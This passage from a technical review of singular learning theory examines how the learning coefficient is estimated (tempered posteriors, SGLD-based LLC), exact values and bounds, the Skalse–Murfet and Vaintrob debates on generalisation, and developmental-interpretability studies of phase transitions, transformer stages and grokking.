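The temperature was high enough for this. The experiments used β = 1/log 20,000, where 20,000 is the number of posterior samples, although n was 1000. The theory allows any constant multiple of 1/log n, but this choice makes the temperature 43% higher than β = 1/log n would, and nβ is only about 100. For m = 4, the best constant function has K ≈ 0.038, so the tempered posterior penalises it by only about 4 nats (units of natural-log probability).

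The next table compares the average excess of nL_n over its value at the truth in two cases. The excess would be λ/β if the samples were spread around W₀, as the theory assumes, and nK + 1/(2β) if they were spread around the best constant.

| Units in the truth | λ | Excess around W₀ | K of the best constant | Excess around the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 50 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 64 | 0.038 | 43 |
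| 5 | 8 | 79 | 0.068 | 73 |

At this temperature, a sampler that stayed near the true weights would disturb them so much that the network fitted worse than a constant.

The wide prior also favours constant functions. About 11% of units drawn from it are inactive over the whole square. By a rough calculation, a unit drawn from it has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching a given one of the true function's lines closely enough. Matching all four lines at m = 4 would multiply the tempered likelihood by only about 50.

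Watanabe's calibration did not have this problem. Its noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1 and its inputs a standard deviation of 3, so predicting zero would have made the fit roughly 6000 nats worse. Because of this difference, the calibration can't validate the estimates of Murfet and colleagues, although their journal version relies on it to do so. The good straight-line fits (R² between 0.98 and 0.99) don't validate the estimates either, because constant functions also produce a straight line.

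The original output might show whether the samples surround the true weights or a constant function. The fitted intercept should be close to nL_n(w₀) if they surround the true weights, and about 38 higher at m = 4 if they surround a constant function. Counting the inactive units in the samples would be a more direct check. A rerun should start at the true weights, use a prior with a standard deviation near 1 and increase n to 100,000 or more. The slopes should then approach 5, 6.5 and 8. If they stayed near 0.5 while the sampled functions still resembled the true function, constant functions would not explain the low slopes.

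### Measuring λ around a trained network

Lau and colleagues, who include Murfet and Wei, later developed an estimator that keeps the sampler close to one solution. It measures the local learning coefficient (LLC), the volume exponent around a particular set of weights w*, such as those of a trained network. They replace the prior with a Gaussian pull towards w* and sample from a density proportional to

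exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), with β = 1/log n.

The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average sampled loss and the loss at w*. Because the loss at w* replaces the unknown intercept, one temperature is enough.

For large networks they use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights down the gradient on a small batch of data, pulls them towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

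The estimate depends on the strength of the pull, γ. On a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature c contributes ½ · nβc/(nβc + γ) to the estimate. This is close to the correct value of ½ when nβc is much larger than γ, and close to zero when it is much smaller. A strong pull therefore makes the estimate undercount weakly curved directions. A weak pull lets the sampler drift to parameters with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the method recovers the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved it.

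Lau and colleagues' main test used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row. Miki Aoyagi had derived the exact λ for these models. Lau and colleagues generated random networks with roughly 1000 to 100 million weights and up to 40 hidden layers, and reduced the rank of about half the matrices. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values across the whole range, both at the true weights and at weights found by training. This is much stronger evidence than the 2020 estimates, because the right answers were known and covered several orders of magnitude.

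The test was limited because its training outputs contained no noise. No weights could fit better than the true ones, so sampling that started at the true weights could not drift to a lower loss. Some chains also diverged. The statement of computing resources gives a total of about 600 experiments, including failures, while the table of settings lists 545. Only 54 of those are for the largest networks, compared with 93 to 100 for each other size, so nearly half of the runs on the largest networks may have failed.

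The same paper applies the estimator to ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues compared only relative values. They used the same sampler settings within each set of runs and removed negative or divergent estimates by hand.

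Even the relative values could be misleading, because the chains were short. They ran for 2500 or 3000 steps with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the estimates use the last tenth of each chain. On a quadratic loss with 50,000 training images, a direction with curvature c would by then contribute about ½(1 − exp(−2.6c)). At c = 0.1 that is less than a quarter of the correct ½, and for smaller curvatures the contribution is nearly proportional to c. The estimate would then partly measure flatness, which should not affect the volume exponent. The differences between training settings could still be real, but confirming them would require longer chains.

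Lau and colleagues themselves warn that too few steps lead to underestimates and that even a slow upward slope in the sampled loss is a bad sign. They recommend choosing a step size at which a standard test for numerical error would accept 90–95% of the steps. (Their instructions for adjusting it are reversed: a lower acceptance rate calls for a smaller step.)

For a network with 1.9 million weights trained on handwritten digits, the estimates were around 1000 and varied little over 80 training runs. That stability does not rule out this kind of error, because a chain that stops too early can give nearly the same wrong answer every time. In another test on a small ReLU network, SGLD agreed with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset. This suggests that small batches cause little error there, but both samplers used the same step size and started from the same weights, so they could both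 be wrong in the same way.

### Exact values and bounds

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) stresses that SGLD estimation has no theoretical guarantee of convergence, citing 2025 work by Hitchcock and Hoogland. Without known values of λ, it is hard to tell whether a chain has run long enough. The paper gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly when K is a polynomial in two weights, or equivalent to one for this purpose.

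The algorithm plots each term of the polynomial as a point whose coordinates are its two exponents. It then takes the convex hull of everything above and to the right of these points, and finds where the diagonal first meets that region. If they meet at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For w₁² + w₂², they meet at (1, 1), so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, they meet at (4, 4), so λ = 1/4. These match the values from measuring areas.

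The rule can fail in the wrong coordinates. For (w₁ − w₂)² it gives 1, although only one direction matters and λ is 1/2. Using u = w₁ − w₂ as a coordinate turns the function into u² and gives the right answer. The new algorithm finds such changes of coordinates in a bounded number of steps, whereas earlier methods could run forever. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used it on small polynomial networks that repeat the same weights in each layer, and found that adding layers can lower λ. The algorithm can supply test cases for samplers, but two weights are far fewer than any practical network has.

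For wider networks, Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds that cover smooth activation functions such as SiLU. The spare hidden units' contribution to the bound can be calculated like a purchase on a budget. The weights entering these units are the budget, the orders of the activation function's nonzero derivatives at zero are the prices, and the weights leaving the units limit how many items one may buy. Their contribution is half the number of items bought, counting fractions.

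Suppose the true function is zero and the network has five SiLU units, with one input, one output and no biases. The bound on λ is half the largest number of terms that can be chosen from SiLU's Taylor series, whose terms have degrees 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. At most five terms can be chosen, their degrees can total at most 5, and fractions of a term are allowed. The first two terms use 3 of that total, and the remaining 2 allows half of the degree-4 term. That makes 2.5 terms, so λ is at most 1.25, compared with 5 from counting the ten weights.

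With a single input, the bound agrees with known values. With two or more inputs, it can be higher than the true value, as Kurumadani shows for reduced-rank regression. An LLC estimate above the bound would show that the sampling was wrong, but an estimate below it could still be wrong.

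## Does the theory explain generalisation, and how did it lead to developmental interpretability?

Even knowing λ exactly would not settle whether it explains why neural networks generalise. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued that it does not. Murfet replied at length, and the two eventually agreed on most of the technical points.

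### Skalse's polynomial

Skalse asks why a neural network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, classifies new images well, when a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should predict new points badly. Redundant weights can't be the whole explanation, because the same network can usually also fit the training images together with randomly labelled test images. It can therefore express many functions that fit the training data and fail on the test data, yet training rarely finds them. Something must favour the functions that generalise, and researchers call this preference the network's inductive bias.

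Singular learning theory seems to offer an explanation: the posterior concentrates where λ is low, low λ means few effective parameters, and few effective parameters mean a simple function. Skalse rejects the last step. His counterexample is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Suppose the only data point is (1, 1). The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit it. Skalse says x⁴ has the lowest λ, so the model is biased towards a needlessly complicated function.

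This example doesn't work. If the inputs vary enough to determine a polynomial, K behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. The coefficients share no parameters, so their contributions to λ add. Each contributes ½, whether or not its true value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the family. The functions differ only in the extra power of log(1/t) in the volume law, which is 10 for the constant 1 and 6 for x⁴. This difference slightly favours the constant. Murfet's first reply said he wasn't sure which function had the lower λ.

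The objection works if its example is changed slightly to f(x) = a + (1 + u³)x⁴. This model gives the constant function 1 at a = 1 and u = −1, where K is quadratic in both parameters, so λ = 1. It gives x⁴ at a = 0 and u = 0, where K is quadratic in a but grows only as u⁶ in u, so λ = ½ + 1/6 = 2/3. The more complicated function therefore has the lower λ. Murfet accepted the general claim without needing a corrected example.

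Skalse also objects that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation for any model class of finite capacity. This somewhat understates what the theory adds, because the classical results only give upper bounds on the error, whereas λ/n predicts its size, and in Watanabe's reduced-rank experiment it was about half what the parameter count implied. But Skalse is right that the practical puzzle is generalisation from datasets that are small relative to the network.

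His own explanation is that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing at random from the weights that fit the data. He argues that if both are true, the machinery of singular learning theory is unnecessary.

### What Murfet and Skalse agreed on

Murfet replied that λ measures how much more precisely one has to specify the weights to bring an almost true network closer to the truth. This depends on the architecture, and he said λ was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in itself. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, is a different quantity.

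Murfet then split the puzzle in two. The first part is how a model with far too many parameters can generalise, given that the BIC penalises each one. He thinks the theory comes close to resolving this, but lists three gaps: whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate, how Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained by gradient descent, and whether some technical conditions hold in practice. The second part is why neural networks, among all overparameterised models, generalise well on natural data. Murfet said the theory doesn't explain this, and Skalse replied that he could not have described his criticism better.

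Murfet still sees a useful reduction. For a single set of weights drawn from the posterior, the expected error is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the loss of the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the fit varies across the posterior. The second puzzle then becomes why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that the reduction is relevant and non-trivial, but expects more progress from studying which functions random weights produce.

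Liam Carroll, who wrote an introductory series on the theory, suggested in the comments that the polynomial example is pathological and that λ correlates reasonably well with Kolmogorov complexity in practice. Skalse agreed that the example is pathological and said that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. Another commenter argued that if a small network generated the data, a larger one has spare units whose weights can move freely, which lowers λ. The five-unit ReLU networks of Murfet and colleagues show this exactly, with λ = 5 when the true function uses three units and λ = 8 when it uses all five. Skalse pointed out that the argument explains success on real data only if the real world resembles a small neural network.

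Murfet conceded that some introductory posts had misled readers. He had come across people at a meeting in Berkeley who believed the theory had solved the second puzzle.

### Vaintrob's objection about finite data

Dmitry Vaintrob doubts that real datasets are large enough for the exact λ to matter. His example in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* is a network with 128 hidden units and 256 weights,

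f(x) = Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx),

with standard normal inputs and a true function of zero. He expands the output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for normal inputs, so that the mean squared output is the sum of the squared coefficients. With the bᵢ between −1 and 1, the squared coefficient of degree k shrinks roughly like exp(−π√k). A dataset much smaller than exp(π√k) therefore can't detect that coefficient. Only odd degrees occur, because tanh is an odd function, and each detectable coefficient adds at most about ½ to the effective λ.

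Vaintrob gave the true λ as 64. Reaching it would take 128 detectable coefficients, which by this count would require more than 10²¹ data points. In a sampling experiment, his estimate of λ kept rising with the square of log n instead of settling at a constant, although he warned that sampling in this regime is unreliable.

The value of 64 for λ was wrong. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at Melbourne, pointed out in the comments that λ is far lower, and Vaintrob says that Watanabe emailed him with the same correction. Kurumadani's rule counts how many of the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on fit into 128. The first 11 add up to 121, and the remaining 7 is 7/23 of the next, which gives about 11.3. λ is half of that, or about 5.65. Only 12 coefficients then need to be detectable, which takes about 3.5 million data points, a large number for 256 weights but far from astronomical.

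Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that the objection stands. He seems to be right for very wide networks of this kind. λ grows like half the square root of the width, so a network with a million hidden units would have λ ≈ 500 and, by the same calculation, would need about 10⁶¹ data points. Gerraty replied that the problem depends on the architecture. In a two-layer linear network followed by a softmax (which turns outputs into probabilities), λ can be independent of the width, so the amount of data needed may not grow either.

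In another post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues more broadly that exact singularities are fragile. In the 3×3 linear network, for example, a true matrix with three singular values of 0.01 has rank 3, so λ is 4.5. But the matrix is so close to zero that it can barely be distinguished from zero using 1000 data points, and the prediction error should behave roughly as if λ were 3.5. The singular values of trained networks' weight matrices decline gradually, so there is often no clear cut-off below which to treat them as zero.

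If Vaintrob is right, an LLC estimate for a large network describes the volume of good weights at one error tolerance, and it may not be possible to estimate the algebraic exponent. He still considers the estimates valuable, and most of the later research relies on changes in them rather than on their exact values.

### From generalisation to phase transitions

In the exchange with Skalse, Murfet located the theory's current value in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure". The idea comes from the free energy formula. Applied to the region around one solution w*, it gives

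F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n.

Suppose solution A has a higher loss than solution B but a lower λ. The posterior puts more weight on A while n is small, because the λ log n term has more effect. The weight shifts to B once n times the difference in loss exceeds log n times the difference in λ. As data accumulate, the posterior should therefore jump from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones.

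Developmental interpretability extends this idea to training. If gradient descent also moves through distinct solutions, a sudden change in the LLC may indicate that the network is forming new internal structure. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2024), *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet said that theory doesn't justify replacing the number of data points with the number of training steps. He treats the analogy as a source of predictions to test.

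The programme took shape within a year, as the dated posts under LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* tag show. Organisers announced a workshop on the theory and AI alignment in April 2023 and held it in June, the same month Carroll's introductory series appeared. "Towards Developmental Interpretability" followed in July, and a call for a conference in August. October brought the announcement of Timaeus, a research organisation devoted to the programme.

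This programme shares researchers and an argument with the 2020 paper, but uses hardly any of its data. Murfet and Wei co-authored the first two studies described below. Those studies measure the LLC with the later estimator of Lau and colleagues and don't build on the fitted slopes or λ estimates of 2020. Murfet told Filan that he had been extremely pessimistic about measuring λ in large networks until Wei and Lau tried SGLD.

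### Polygons in a toy model

Zhongtian Chen, Lau and colleagues tested the idea in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). Superposition is when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Their network has 18 parameters, and it compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Only one input is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane. They found that the loss has critical points, where its gradient is zero, when the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A square represents four of the six inputs, a pentagon five, and a hexagon all six.

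If the network outputs zero for the inputs it ignores, the lowest mean squared error is about 0.111 for a square, 0.069 for a pentagon and 0.048 for a hexagon. The pentagon ignores one input, whose two weights and bias can all move slightly without changing the output. If the loss is quadratic in every other direction except rotations, λ is 1.5 lower for the pentagon than for the hexagon. With Gaussian noise of unit variance, and ignoring terms that stay bounded as n grows, the pentagon has the lower free energy until n reaches about 1000, after which the hexagon does.

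Chen and colleagues found such switches in the posterior as the sample size n increased. During gradient descent, the loss fell in steps while the estimated LLC rose in steps. Murfet was pleasantly surprised that the free energy formula worked at such small n. In this model, the loss and λ of known solutions predict which one the posterior will prefer at a given n, but not the training step at which gradient descent will jump.

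### Stages in small transformers

The next study was of transformers, the architecture behind language models. Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues released it in 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, and a journal published it in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. In-context learning is the ability to improve predictions using earlier parts of the same input. The researchers' language model had two attention layers and about three million parameters. They estimated the LLC throughout training and placed the boundaries between stages where the LLC curve flattened.

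| Training steps (approximate) | Main development |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicting the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learning common longer phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it |
| 17,000–50,000 | Little further structural change |

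The LLC rose over most of training but fell slightly in the third stage, so a model does not always become more complex as it develops. A second transformer, trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input, also developed in stages.

These boundaries are hard to see in the loss curve. Murfet said reading stages into the curve's small bumps would feel like reading tea leaves without the other measurements. He also said the absolute LLC values for language models are most likely wrong, but that he trusts changes in them more. Preliminary results on GPT-2 Small, a much larger model, showed similar stages.

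Hoogland and colleagues located the boundaries after training and then found that they coincided in time with changes in structure and behaviour. Because each model has only a few boundaries and structure forms throughout training, some matches could occur by chance. Fixing the rule for finding boundaries on some runs and testing it on others would give more convincing evidence.

Larger models make the problem harder because they learn many things at once. One part of the network may be reorganising while another memorises the names of US presidents, and an LLC for the whole network could miss the change. Researchers therefore developed refined LLCs, which vary only the weights in one component or measure the loss on one kind of data. Hoogland discussed how these helped find a previously unknown circuit in a language model in an interview, *38.2 - Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*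 (Filan, 2024). By November 2026, researchers had applied the LLC and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026).

### Does the LLC predict anything in advance?

Grokking looks like a good test case. A network first memorises its training data, and much later its accuracy on new data rises sharply. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with 1024 hidden units and squared activations to add numbers modulo 53, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Although they estimated the LLC from training data alone, it closely followed the validation loss. The LLC peaked before the networks generalised,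 then fell as validation accuracy climbed.

An early peak in the LLC might warn that generalisation is coming, but Cullen and colleagues did not test whether it could be used to predict this. A peak can also be recognised only once the decline has begun. The trace of the Hessian, an ordinary measure of curvature, peaked before generalisation too. The two measures diverged only after the networks had generalised, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. A proper test could use half of the 100 runs to choose a warning rule and the other half to check whether the LLC gives earlier or more reliable warnings than the trace.

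The group explains grokking as a move from a memorising solution with high λ to a generalising one with low λ. Their formulas do not show that λ falls in this way. For 1024 hidden units, the formula for memorisation gives a λ of at most 27,136, while the one for the final solution gives 80,896. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the memorisation formula treats the first layer as frozen and the other lets every weight vary. Cullen and colleagues note that the final λ would be lower if the solution effectively used fewer hidden units, but it would fall below the memorisation bound only if the solution used about a third of them or fewer. The measured decline in the LLC is therefore much better evidence for their explanation than the formulas are.

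*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, concludes that evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective and that nobody has yet demonstrated that they can predict a transition before it occurs.

*Patterning* (2026) tests the theory in a different way, by changing the training data to influence which structure a network develops. The method uses susceptibilities, which measure how a quantity averaged over the posterior responds to a small change in the data. Inverting that relationship suggests which data to add or remove. In a small language model, reweighting the data sped up or delayed the formation of induction heads. In another experiment, networks learned to recognise balanced parentheses, a task that several algorithms can solve perfectly on the training data. Choosing data that changed the LLCs of the competing solutions influenced which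 algorithm the networks learned. This is stronger evidence than a match between two curves, because the theory indicated the direction of the effect before training. The theory still doesn't forecast when an ordinary training run will undergo a transition.
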